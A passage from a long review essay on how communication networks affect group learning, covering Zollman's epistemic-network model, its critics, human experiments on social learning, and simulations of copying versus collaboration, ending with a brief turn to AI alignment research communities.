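
Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get disappointing results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The two results together lower D's odds from 1.94 to 0.86, a belief of 0.46. All four researchers now use the old treatment, so they get no new evidence and never learn that the new one is better. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

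If D had not seen C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 0.56. D would have tested the new treatment again and might have discovered the mistake.

Scientists who make the opposite mistake, wrongly thinking the new treatment is better, keep using it, so they keep collecting evidence against it and eventually change their minds. When the old treatment is the better one, the scientists in every network in the model end up using it.

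### The full model

Zollman took the rules from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each scientist starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, about how likely the new method is to be better than the old one. In each round, each scientist uses the method they think is better, sees their own results and their neighbours', and updates their belief. A run ends in failure when everyone uses the old method, and in success when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

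Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, give the numbers. The old method works 50 per cent of the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each scientist makes 1,000 trials a round. If the two possible rates are 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, and a scientist sees s successes and f failures of the new method, then

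new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(s − f)

With ε = 0.001, 30 more failures than successes in a batch of 1,000 would lower a belief of 0.52 to 0.49. An excess of that size is common, and about 46 per cent of all batches contain more failures than successes even though the new method is better.

Zollman compared a ring, a complete network and a wheel, which is a ring with one member linked to everyone. The ring succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, and the order for speed was the reverse. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Among networks of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted failure better than any other common measure, and clustering added a little to the prediction. How unevenly the links were distributed made no difference, so the wheel seems to succeed less often than the ring because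 of its extra links rather than because it has a centre.

People in well-connected groups changed their minds together. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the other to have no one testing it in the next round.

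In a 2010 version, Zollman let the scientists consider a range of possible success rates and got the same ranking. Stubborn initial beliefs also kept the scientists from abandoning the better method after a few bad results. But scientists with both stubborn beliefs and sparse links never agreed.

Research on peptic ulcers is the usual historical illustration. Doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the mid-twentieth century, but researchers later identified a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, as the main cause. The received view is that doctors abandoned the idea because of one large study by a prominent gastroenterologist. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) re-examine this account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*.

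### How often a complete network gives up

In a complete network, everyone sees the same evidence, so everyone multiplies their odds by the same factor and the most optimistic scientist stays the most optimistic. Testing ends when that scientist's belief falls below 0.5.

The chance of this happening by mistake is easy to estimate. Take 100 cases in which the most optimistic scientist starts with a belief of 0.9, and suppose that belief is well founded, so the new method is better in 90 of them. In the other ten, the results eventually pull the belief down to 0.5. But a well-founded belief of 0.5 is right half the time, so for every case that reaches 0.5 correctly, another must reach it by bad luck. The group therefore abandons the better method in about 10 of the 90 cases where it is better, or 11 per cent. For a starting belief of p, the chance is

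(1 − p) / p

Averaging this over random starting beliefs gives a failure rate of about 11 per cent for a complete network of ten and 1 per cent for one of 100. The rate is lower for the larger group because it is more likely to include someone very optimistic. Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations of 100 scientists had a similar failure rate of 0.88 per cent.

In a ring, each scientist sees only three sets of results. Someone on the far side of the ring may have better luck and keep testing, so all testing ends only after several partly separate runs of bad luck.

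The estimate assumes that each batch of results moves beliefs only slightly. If batches are more informative, beliefs jump past 0.5 instead of gradually falling to it, and a belief that has fallen to 0.1 is mistaken much less often than one that has fallen to 0.5. The complete network then makes fewer mistakes, so the ring has less room to do better.

### Is the range narrow?

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent and above. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the ring always succeeded and the complete network succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time. However, the ring took 1,977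 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data per round and a small difference between the methods. Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks stays the same at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but at many settings they could detect no difference between the networks.

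This is a strong objection to any general claim that scientists should communicate less. It is less clear whether the range is narrow in practice, because the main charts assume 1,000 trials per scientist per round. When the two success rates are close, the difficulty of telling them apart depends on the difference between them multiplied by the square root of the number of trials. Telling 52.5 from 50 per cent with 20 trials at a time is about as hard as telling 50.35 from 50 per cent with 1,000. Rosenstock and colleagues did find a larger advantage for the ring when each scientist ran fewer trials per round.

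They also point out that withholding data is an odd way to fix a shortage of data. Scientists could instead keep testing a method that looks worse, or agree on how much evidence they need before dropping one. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring does better than the complete network when they do this rarely, but the order reverses when they do it often.

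Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, found that a network can also have too few links. They simulated groups of 3 to 96 agents who each made one trial per round, and counted how many favoured the better option after 2,000 rounds. Fewer links were better only in groups of up to eight. In groups of 12 or more, the best networks had about 35 per cent of the possible links. After 10,000 rounds the best share was closer to 20 per cent, because information had more time to spread. Rosenstock and colleagues let each run continue until the group had settled, so they counted slow learning as a delay rather than a failure.

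Networks with the same average accuracy can differ in risk. In groups of 48, Jonard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of agents were right on average, both in very sparse networks and in networks with 78 per cent of the possible links. Most runs in the sparse networks ended with roughly that share of the group right, whereas in the dense networks everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest.

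### No direct test with people

Nobody seems to have tested Zollman's prediction directly on human groups. A direct test would give people one option they know well and another they can learn about only by using it, assign them to sparse or dense networks, and record which option each group settles on. Rosenstock and colleagues cite the number-guessing experiment by Mason and colleagues as some evidence for a similar effect. But in that game any guess revealed something about the curve, so a group could not lose access to the evidence it needed.

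Cost may be one reason for the gap. Suppose complete networks of ten fail 11 per cent of the time and rings fail 3 per cent. An experiment would need about 155 groups of each kind, or 3,100 people, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Making the better option more obvious would save time but would also remove the effect. A cheaper design would start everyone with weak evidence for the new option. If the most optimistic person began at 0.66, as D did, a complete network of people who reasoned like the agents would fail about half the time.

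### Letting someone else take the risk

The closest experiments use bandit games, in which people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. In the working paper *Experimenting with Strategic Experimentation* (Grosse 2010, University of Jena), people chose between one safe option and two risky ones. When someone tried a risky option, their neighbours could wait and learn from the result without taking the risk themselves.

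An invented example shows how strong that temptation can be. A person who tries a new option gives up 10 points for a 20 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth 5 points in each of the next 20 rounds. The expected gain is 20 points, so a person alone should try it. A person whose neighbour is about to try it can save the 10 points by waiting a round, and the delay loses only 1 point on average. If everyone has several neighbours and reasons this way, nobody may try it.

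Grosse found that group size affected risk-taking broadly as game theory predicts, but behaviour differed substantially from the predictions when people in the same network had different numbers of neighbours. They reacted to changes among their direct neighbours but did not choose the best response to their own position.

Zollman's scientists never have to choose between making a sacrifice to learn something and waiting for others to do it, because they always use the method that currently looks better. The Jena experiment also looked at how much risk people took, whereas Zollman's prediction is about which option a group ends up with.

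A similar network effect could also arise if people wait for others to experiment. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's theoretical model in *Experimentation in Networks*, agents who look ahead end up with less information in denser networks, because an agent who expects news from many neighbours has less reason to keep experimenting.

An experiment from Utrecht suggests the opposite. In *Learning in social networks* (Hofstra, Corten and Buskens, 2015), people chose among options of uncertain profitability, learning from their own choices and from their network. People with more neighbours made more profitable choices, and so did people in denser networks. Neither being on the routes between other people nor the centralisation of the network had any effect.

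This is the closest evidence from human groups on network density, and it favours more links. It does not refute Zollman's model. Dense networks learn faster in that model too, so a measure that counts early rounds can favour them, as in the oil search. The players also had no familiar option with a known payoff to fall back on, and in Zollman's model the flow of evidence stops when agents return to such an option.

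### People who trust their own signal too much

In Zollman's model, scientists give a neighbour's trial the same weight as one of their own. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, tested whether people weigh evidence similarly, using a simpler task in which evidence arrives only once.

Groups of 18 had to guess whether a hidden state was white or blue. Each person received a private signal that had a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Everybody then guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, until nobody had changed their mind for three rounds. Participants earned $20 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was right and $5 if it was wrong. The main experiment had 833 participants in 41 sessions of ten games, with one network per session. Participants could see a drawing of the whole network.

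The experiment used seven networks. One was a complete network, one was a star, and one had three or more cliques joined by a shared hub. Two had a clique of nine and nine outsiders, who were linked either all to one member of the clique (the gatekeeper) or each to a different member. The last two each had two cliques of nine, joined by one link in one network and three in the other.

The second round tested how people use evidence. Someone with a blue signal in the complete network might see 12 white guesses and 5 blue ones. If every guess matches the guesser's signal, the probability that the state is white is 99.4 per cent. First guesses matched signals about 92 per cent of the time, but the probability is still above 98 per cent after allowing for this, so the person should switch to white.

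People whose first guess matched the majority around them nearly always kept it. Those in the minority often kept theirs too, as the first column shows. The second column shows how often people followed a neighbour who disagreed with them and had seen everything they had seen and more.

| Network | Minority members who switched, round 2 | Followed a better-informed neighbour who disagreed, round 3 |
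|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | – |
| Star | 48% (hub only) | 46% |
| Cliques with a shared hub | 54% | 36% |
| Clique with one gatekeeper | 35% | 43% of outsiders, 29% of clique members |
| Clique with separate outsiders | 58% | 60% |
| Two cliques, one link | 57% | 21% |
| Two cliques, three links | 54% | 25% |

The complete network pooled information best, though imperfectly. Only one of its 38 games ended with most members wrong. Networks with a hub did about as well when the signals were almost evenly split, but did little better when a large majority of signals were right. The hub saw everyone's first guess, so the whole group could have been right by the third round by following the hub. But hubs often stuck to their own signals, and their neighbours often ignored the hub.

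By contrast, networks built around large cliques matched the complete network when most signals were right but often failed when the signals were close to even. Even perfect reasoners would sometimes fail on these networks. For example, in the clique with separate outsiders, if six of the nine clique members get the wrong signal and everyone else gets the right one, the whole group settles on the wrong answer, because no clique member can see more than one outsider.

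To find out why people ignored well-informed neighbours, Agranov and colleagues repeated the gatekeeper games without giving the gatekeeper a private signal, and everybody knew this. The other 17 people got the same signals as before. More than 70 per cent of the mistakes by gatekeepers who had originally been in the minority disappeared, and others followed the gatekeeper more often. The group did better with one signal fewer, presumably because the gatekeeper no longer had a signal of their own to stick to. In the original games, people were more likely to follow a well-informed neighbour who had just changed their guess, which fits the idea that they doubted whether the neighbour was learning from anyone else. But Agranov and colleagues calculate that people followed well-informed neighbours too rarely for this doubt to be fully rational.

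Two earlier results suggest that the difficulty is general. In seven-person networks, according to the same researchers' survey, about 10 per cent of Indian villagers and half of Mexican students reasoned like Bayesians. The others behaved more like people who follow the majority of their neighbours' recent guesses. Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in Networks*, placed people in networks of 40, and no group got every member to the right answer.

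These experiments cannot test Zollman's prediction, because the evidence does not depend on what people choose. A group that settles on white still receives its blue signals, and a complete network gives everyone all the information at once, so there is no continued testing for a sparse network to preserve. The experiments do cast doubt on the model's assumption that people give enough weight to what they learn from neighbours. If people in Zollman's situation also gave too little weight to their neighbours' results, an unlucky run would persuade fewer of them to stop testing, and the complete network might fail less often than the model predicts. This is a guess, because Agranov and colleagues' participants saw one another's conclusions rather than trial results.

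### Right answers without the reasoning

People who see only a conclusion can adopt it without understanding it. *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) used three questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people think of 10.

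The researchers ran five sessions of 20 people. In one session nobody had neighbours. The others used a complete network, a random network, a network with highly connected hubs and a highly clustered network. People answered each question five times, first alone and then after seeing their neighbours' earlier answers. They earned money for every correct answer, but the software did not show which answers were correct.

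In three of the four networks, people improved more between their first and last attempts at a question than people without neighbours did. But on their first attempt at the next question, they did no better than people without neighbours. Rahwan and colleagues call this an "unreflective copying bias". People recognised that a neighbour's answer was right and their own was wrong, but they did not become more suspicious of their first thought.

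Unlike the other groups, the one in the clustered network did not improve significantly even within a question. The researchers suggest that this network was too poorly connected to spread the right answers, and across all the networks, people with shorter routes to the rest of their group did better (a correlation of 0.38). But each network was tested with only one group, so the clustered group may have had fewer people who solved the questions at the start, or had them in worse positions to spread the answers. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in reasoning from one question to the next.

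Fast communication helped here because a correct answer is easier to recognise than to find. Zollman's scientists, by contrast, can check a conclusion only by running more trials, and they stop running them when everyone agrees that the new method is worse.

### Choosing whom to follow

In all these experiments the researchers decided who could see whom, but in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) let people choose. Participants on Mechanical Turk, in groups of 12, estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots, one per round. In each round everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots and others got plots with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew how good their plot was compared with the others. After ten rounds the software reshuffled who got the clear plots.

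The first experiment had 719 participants. Some worked alone, some had three fixed neighbours, and some could choose up to three people to follow after each round. People with neighbours made an estimate, saw their neighbours' estimates and could revise their own. Everyone then learned how well they and the others had done.

People who chose their neighbours made errors 17 per cent smaller than people with fixed neighbours, and the error of the group's average estimate was 18 per cent smaller. In the second half of each ten-round period, when people had had time to find the best performers, these gaps grew to 36 and 40 per cent. The average estimate of a group that could choose its neighbours was also more accurate than the estimates of the best member of a group whose members worked alone.

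The second experiment, with 702 participants, varied whose results people could see. Those who saw everyone's results had errors 20 per cent smaller than those who saw only their own. They were also better at choosing whom to follow. The correlation between people's performance and their number of followers was 0.62 when everyone's results were visible, 0.30 when people saw only their own and 0.20 when they saw no results.

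The networks became more centralised as people connected to the best performers, then slightly less so after the reshuffle, while people searched for new ones. Centralisation cannot explain the whole improvement, because even the best performers gained from seeing others' estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues found that people tended to keep their first estimate when it was accurate and change it when it was not, so the best performers could use others' estimates in the rounds where their own were wrong.

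Participants in Agranov and colleagues' experiment distrusted a well-placed neighbour whose record they could not check, while people in this experiment followed neighbours whose results they had seen. Being able to see a neighbour's results may explain the difference, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

The experiment randomised whether participants could choose their neighbours, not the shape of the resulting network, so it does not show that a centralised network would do equally well if somebody imposed it. Participants who could see the results also learned after every round how accurate each estimate had been, whatever the group believed. The scientists in Zollman's model lack this feedback. Once they have all abandoned a better treatment, they see no new results from it and have no colleague still testing it whom they could follow.

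## Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in so many respects that their results can conflict without any of them being wrong. The table covers the main ones.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people could see and copy | Outcome measured | Groups | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring (2006) | Extra links, hubs, number of colours | Neighbours' colours, sometimes everyone's | Time to solve | 38 games, 55 students | Short paths, among ring-based networks |
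| Number guessing (2008) | Number and arrangement of links | Neighbours' guesses and noisy scores; any number allowed | Share of people at the best peak, mostly averaged over 15 rounds | 56 | Complete on one peak, small-world on three, lattice on the needle |
| Colouring and consensus (2010) | Clustering and path length, with links held equal | Neighbours' colours | Time to solve | 36 games, 36 students | Cliques for colouring, random links for consensus |
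| Oil search (2012) | Path length and clustering, three neighbours each | Neighbours' spots and points; any spot allowed | Points over 15 rounds | 232 games, 29 sessions | Short paths |
| Attack game (2015) | Clustering, path length, number of links | Neighbours' clues and theories, no scores | Pay for time spent with correct answers | 51 runs | Cliques, narrowly |
| Remedy game (2016) | One group of six, or pairs with visits | Exact recipes and scores | Reaching a remedy that joins two lines | 24 | Pairs with visits |
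| Routes (2018) | Timing and amount of contact | Partners' latest routes and lengths | Best route and average route | 514 trials, 309 people | Occasional contact on the best route; little difference from constant contact on the average |
| Murder mystery (2019) | Centralisation, clustering, number of links | Neighbours' clues and answers, no scores | Correct answers at the end | 180 | Hub-and-spoke, narrowly over complete |
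| Data scientists (2020) | Number of links, path length, clustering | Neighbours' better models, with prompts to copy; one change at a time | Best and average model at the end | 8 pairs | Lattice |
| Hidden state (2026) | Number and arrangement of links | Neighbours' guesses, no scores | Correct guesses | 41 sessions | Complete |

The sharpest conflict is between the oil search, where shorter paths were associated with higher earnings, and the data scientists' competition, where the network with longer paths won every time. In both experiments, people searched for a good solution and could see how good their neighbours' solutions were. An explanation that covers only the difference between colouring puzzles and inventions does not explain this conflict.

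### "Connectivity" means several things

A "better connected" group in the table may have more neighbours per person, shorter paths, tighter clusters, no subgroups or more frequent contact. Results about path length cannot contradict results about timing. Papers can also describe the same experiment differently. *Collective minds* presents the remedy game as a study of both the topology and the temporal order of collaboration, while Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, attribute the contrast to group structure. Both descriptions fit the design because the pairs were separate and also met late.

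The oil search held the number of neighbours fixed, but that does not separate the effects of path length from those of clustering. *Experimenting with Networks* describes an experiment on the spread of health behaviour that has the same limitation, in which the researcher rewired a clustered lattice into a random network.

Both the oil search and the competition compared networks with different path lengths, so the ambiguity of the word does not resolve the conflict between their results. However, the two experiments covered different ranges of path length and density. The oil-search networks had average path lengths between 2.20 and 3.87 and only 20 per cent of the possible links. In the competition, the groups of ten used either a complete network, with a path length of 1, or a lattice, with a path length of 1.67 and 44 per cent of the possible links.

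Both results could therefore be true of the same kind of problem if groups do better as paths shorten from four steps to about two, then worse as they shorten further. Brackbill and Centola compared only two networks, from opposite ends of the range, because Lazer and Friedman's theory predicts that performance changes steadily in between. But if performance peaks in the middle, two networks are not enough to find the peak.

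The number-guessing study gives weak support for the idea that groups do best at an intermediate path length. On the curve with three peaks, the small-world network, with an average path length of 2.61, beat both the complete network (1.00) and the lattice (3.08). But the random network did worst, even though its path length was 2.57. Path length cannot explain the gap between the random and small-world networks, so it must be due to chance or something else about how the links were arranged.

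### Smooth problems and rugged ones

Hemmatian and colleagues state the usual rule that densely connected groups do best on smooth landscapes and less efficient networks do better as landscapes become more rugged. The best evidence from humans comes from number guessing, where the most successful network changed with the curve while the kind of player, the software and the set of networks stayed the same.

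The oil search is evidence against this rule, although Hemmatian and colleagues include it in their human evidence for the rule. The map had local peaks everywhere, and efficient networks still did better. Ruggedness alone therefore does not explain why the oil search results conflict with those of the competition.

The difficulty of leaving a local peak explains more of the disagreement. In the oil search, players could leave a peak with one click. In the competition, they could leave only by copying someone better. In the remedy game and on the needle curve, they lost points by leaving. Sparse or separated groups did better in those last three cases.

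The route experiment may also fit this explanation, because the advantage of occasional contact largely disappeared once the software saved people's best routes, which made it safer to try others. But the data on near misses better support Bernstein and colleagues' own explanation, that players stayed close to their saved routes.

This account is weaker because it was devised after the results were known. A direct test would run the competition twice, once allowing participants to keep a worse model for a few rounds and once not allowing it.

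Tasks also differ in whether agreement is the goal. *Collective minds* suggests that full connectivity helps people's memories and beliefs converge, while partial connectivity helps groups build complex inventions. Consistent with this, random links across the group sped up agreement in the consensus game. In a search problem, convergence helps only if the group has already found a good solution.

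### Totals, final scores and best solutions

In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, efficient networks lead early and lose late, so the choice of score can decide the winner. If an efficient network leads by *a* points per round for the first *t* rounds and then trails by *b* points per round, its total stays ahead until round

t(1 + a/b)

If the efficient network leads by 10 points per round for five rounds and then trails by 5 points per round, the two networks' total scores are equal after round 15. A researcher who compares total points at that stage would report a tie, while one who compares scores in the last round would report a clear win for the inefficient network.

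This does not seem to explain the conflict, because the efficient oil-search groups had still not fallen behind by round 15. The artificial players that He and colleagues put on the same networks finished with no detectable difference between networks. He and colleagues point out that a longer game would give more weight to this final phase and so reduce the measured advantage of short paths. It would not reverse that advantage.

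Efficient networks don't always produce the highest total scores either. On the three-peak curve, small-world groups led on a measure averaged over all 15 rounds, and their lead was largest in the first half of the game.

The choice between measuring best and average solutions has a clearer effect. In the route experiment, constant contact looks harmful if we compare best routes and harmless if we compare average ones. In the simulation in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links to random networks always raised the highest level of development that the population reached, but always lowered the number of different traits that it invented. The average payoff in the same networks was highest at an intermediate number of links. Researchers who reported only one of these measures could recommend more links, fewer links or an intermediate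 number, depending on the measure.

This explanation still doesn't resolve the sharpest conflict, because the lattices in the competition finished ahead on both the best and the average model.

### How much could be chance?

An experiment with ten groups per network has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations of the group scores. For the same chance, the difference must be about 1.2 with 12 groups per network and about 0.7 with 30. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Derex and Boyd's earlier totem-pole game had ten groups on each side, so it could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. Its null result therefore does not show that separation makes no difference when people can explore freely.

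Small samples also make it hard to rank networks that performed similarly. In the attack game, groups in the ring network earned the least overall, but Shore and colleagues report that groups in the rewired caveman network did worst when playing for the first time. The order of these two networks is therefore too uncertain to support a theory.

Chance is a poor explanation for the sharpest conflict, though. The lattices won all eight pairs in the competition, and the oil-search data, even on the stricter test by network, are hard to reconcile with a sizeable advantage for long paths. If one ranking held everywhere, at least one of these results would have to be a considerable fluke.

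### Strict copying with small steps

The competition and the oil search also differed in how readily people copied and how far they could move in one step. Shore and colleagues add that people explored more in the efficient oil-search networks than in the inefficient ones, the opposite of what the 2007 theory requires. However, the difference was small in the rounds before anyone nearby had found the main peak.

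The experiments cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Restricted steps | Jumps anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eager copying | Data scientists, remedy game: sparse or separated groups did better | Artificial players on oil maps: short paths did slightly better or made no clear difference |
| Looser copying | No human experiment | People in the oil search: short paths did better |

Frequent copying alone does not seem to make sparse networks better, since the artificial players copied more than people did and still did no better in networks with long paths. Apparently, people's search must also be restricted. The number-guessing results are hard to fit with this explanation, because students could type any number and sparse networks still did better on the two harder curves. Losing points on distant guesses may have effectively restricted search on the needle curve, but that explanation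 is less convincing for the three-peak curve.

Of the five explanations, this one best accounts for the conflicting results of the competition and the oil search. The two experiments differed in both copying and step restrictions, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in results. Two simulations isolate parts of the problem by keeping the agents' steps local and varying how the agents use their links.

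### Copying the best or following the majority

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds. A solution is a string of 15 yes-or-no choices, so there are 32,768 of them. In each round, an agent looks at the solutions of three randomly chosen contacts and picks one by a fixed rule:

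- Under the best-member rule, it picks the solution with the highest score.
- Under the conformity rule, it picks the most common solution. If all three differ, it picks none.

The agent adopts the solution it picked only if that solution scores higher than its own, so even a conformist never adopts a worse solution just because it is popular. If the solution doesn't score higher, the agent changes one of its own 15 choices and keeps the change if its score improves.

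The rules treat rare discoveries very differently. Suppose that a share *f* of an agent's contacts hold the best solution in the group. An agent using the best-member rule picks it if at least one of the three contacts has it, and a conformist picks it if at least two do. The chances are approximately

best member: 1 − (1 − f)³

conformity: 3f² − 2f³

If 1 per cent of contacts hold the solution, an agent's chance of adopting it is 3 per cent under the best-member rule and 0.03 per cent under conformity. At 10 per cent, the chances are 27 and 2.8 per cent, and at 50 per cent they are 88 and 50 per cent. Under conformity, a new solution spreads slowly until a fair number of agents have it, then almost as fast as under the best-member rule.

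The conformist rule prevents nearly all copying at the start. When 100 agents draw random solutions from 32,768, there is an 86 per cent chance that no two are the same. Conformists must then improve their solutions on their own until some of them reach the same one. Barkoczi similarly explains in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* that the rule slows learning because a person has to wait for several others to adopt a solution first.

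Barkoczi and Galesic ran both rules on a complete network, a lattice, and eight networks they built with the procedure Mason and Watts had used for the oil search. Each agent had 99 neighbours in the complete network and 19 in the others. They averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

On rugged landscapes, inefficient networks had higher final scores when agents copied the best member, but efficient networks had higher final scores when agents conformed. Across the ten networks, the correlation between final score and diameter (the number of steps between the two members farthest apart) was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under conformity. The ranking of the networks also reversed between the two rules on the landscape from the oil search.

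Barkoczi and Galesic conclude that groups do well when they combine a fast network with a slow copying rule, which keeps solutions diverse, or a slow network with a fast rule, which spreads the good ones. Conformity gave better final scores than copying the best member in every network, but copying the best member gave better scores early on. When the landscape had a single peak, all the agents eventually reached it, and those copying the best member reached it first.

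On rugged landscapes, agents who looked at nine contacts ended with lower scores than those who looked at three, whichever rule they used. An agent who looks at fewer contacts is more likely to miss the group's current favourite solution and continue its own search. A complete network may therefore harm performance less if its members look at only a few contacts at a time.

### Do people follow the majority?

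The data scientists' competition is a close test, in people, of the half of the model in which group members copy the best performer. Participants copied better models, and the less efficient network performed better. No experiment has tested the other half by making people follow the majority and comparing efficient with inefficient networks.

Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows the exact strategies players used in the oil search, but argue that players probably did something similar to conformity. Players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or all three of their neighbours had it.

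Players who cared only about points would also copy shared spots more often, because two neighbours are more likely to be on the same spot if it pays well. To separate the effect of popularity from the effect of payoff, a researcher would have to compare spots that pay the same but have different numbers of neighbours on them. Brackbill and Centola make a related criticism of earlier experiments, that the signals people received did not clearly distinguish how popular a solution was from how good it was.

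In the murder mystery, many complete networks stayed with the false suspect, which shows what can happen when people see how popular an answer is but not how good it is. The model's conformists check the score before they switch, so this result does not refute the model. But the model's favourable result for conformity applies only to problems where people can tell whether the popular solution is better than their own.

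In the model, everyone in a group also follows the same rule for the whole run. Players in the oil-search experiment increasingly copied their most successful neighbour as the game went on, so they may have shifted from one rule towards the other. Barkoczi and Galesic leave mixtures of rules to later research.

### Lending a skill instead of a solution

Akçakır and colleagues keep the rule of copying the best neighbour, but their agents can also *collaborate*, which means asking neighbours what improvements they can see from the agent's position. The idea is that people with different training notice different things. A cardiologist, for example, may notice signs of a heart problem that a gastroenterologist would miss.

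Sixteen agents search a map of 100 by 100 cells that the researchers made by the same procedure as the oil-search maps. Every agent and every cell has one of 100 skills, assigned at random. An agent always knows the scores of the eight cells around it, as well as any cell within six units that matches its own skill. When its turn comes, it does one of two things:

- With probability *p* it collaborates. It learns the scores of the cells within six units of its own position that match its neighbours' skills, and moves to the best cell it knows.
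- With probability 1 − *p* it copies. It moves to its best neighbour's cell if that beats every cell it can see for itself. Otherwise it moves to the best cell it can see.

In either case, the agent stays where it is if it finds nothing better than its current cell. The main simulations stop when no agent moves for a full round.

Links help collaborators because they let each agent evaluate more cells. Away from the edge of the map, an agent has 104 cells within six units that are not directly next to it, and about one of them matches any given skill. An agent working alone can therefore evaluate about nine other cells. A collaborating agent in the middle of a line has two neighbours and can evaluate about 11. In a complete network, it has 15 neighbours and can evaluate about 23. An agent that can evaluate more cells gets stuck in fewer places. Collaboration also leaves it on its own part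 of the map, whereas copying moves it to where a neighbour already is.

The line had higher best and average scores than the complete network when agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, and lower ones when they only collaborated. The two networks' scores crossed at intermediate values of *p*. As Akçakır and colleagues added random links to the line, the average score fell if agents only copied and rose if they only collaborated. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that performance peaks at an intermediate path length, at least when agents only copy or only collaborate.

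The more often agents collaborated, the better the group's best solution became, but the worst member's score fell and inequality increased. Without any copying, members on low peaks could not benefit from a colleague's success. A little copying brought the average close to that of groups that mostly copied, because all members eventually reached the best member's solution.

### Collaborate first, copy later

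This trade-off suggests collaborating first and copying later. Akçakır and colleagues had agents collaborate for the first *k* of ten rounds and copy for the rest. The line did better when agents copied from the start (*k* = 0), but the complete network did better on both the best and the average score when they collaborated for at least one round first.

In the complete network, a single round of copying at the end raises everyone to the best member's score, so the average equals the best. In the line, good solutions need more time to spread, and the average drops if the group starts copying too late. With *k* = 10 nobody ever copies, and the average falls suddenly in both networks.

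Akçakır and colleagues explain that the complete network's speed does no harm because the group can no longer explore by the time agents start copying. This makes sense after several rounds of collaboration but is less convincing after one, when each agent has made at most one move and many could presumably still improve their solutions.

The model also makes collaboration easy. Asking 15 neighbours for advice takes no longer than asking two, and every skill is equally useful on average. In a further simulation, Akçakır and colleagues limited how many neighbours an agent could consult at a time, which reduced the benefit of collaboration and of dense networks. Sparse networks still did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks when they mostly collaborated.

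### What people have tested of this model

The data scientists' competition is again the closest test of the copying half in humans. But it compared a complete network with a lattice rather than a line, and its software restricted search as well as encouraging copying.

No experiment has directly tested the collaboration half with people. Akçakır and colleagues point out that groups did better with efficient communication in most earlier experiments, and take this as a sign that people do more than copy. But two of the three experiments they cite are colouring games, in which copying a neighbour's colour creates a conflict. The third is the oil search, where players could see their neighbours' spots and points but could not ask what a neighbour would try from the player's position. The complete network's success among collaborating agents resembles the oil-search result, but this does not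 show that the same process produced both.

The attack game came closer, because people could pass on clues without passing on a conclusion. People with more neighbours earned more, as one would expect from the model. But they could also look up their neighbours' theories over the same links, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of sharing clues from the effect of copying answers.

Nobody has tested "collaborate first, copy later" on people. The route experiment alternated between solitary work and contact, but participants had no separate way to share a skill, and the groups of three were too small to compare networks.

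A direct test of either model would independently vary the network and the way people use it, for example by letting some groups only copy solutions and others only exchange suggestions. This may not require a very large experiment. Suppose that groups in sparse networks do better than groups in denser ones by 0.8 standard deviations when people copy, and worse by 0.8 when they collaborate. With 13 groups in each of the four combinations, or 52 in all, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reversal. The attack game already used 51 runs. If collaboration only removed the advantage of sparse networks, researchers would need about 200 groups for the same chance of detecting the difference.

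## What the results imply for simulations of research communities such as alignment

In many simulations, people who can all see one another's work agree too early on a poor solution. Some philosophers infer that too many connections between scientists can harm their field. The same worry could apply to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because many of its researchers read the same online forums.

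Simulations can inform us about a research field only if real people behave enough like the simulated ones and the field resembles the situation in which people behave that way. The experiments provide direct evidence about the first condition. The second depends on how the field judges and shares its results.

### Advice for science

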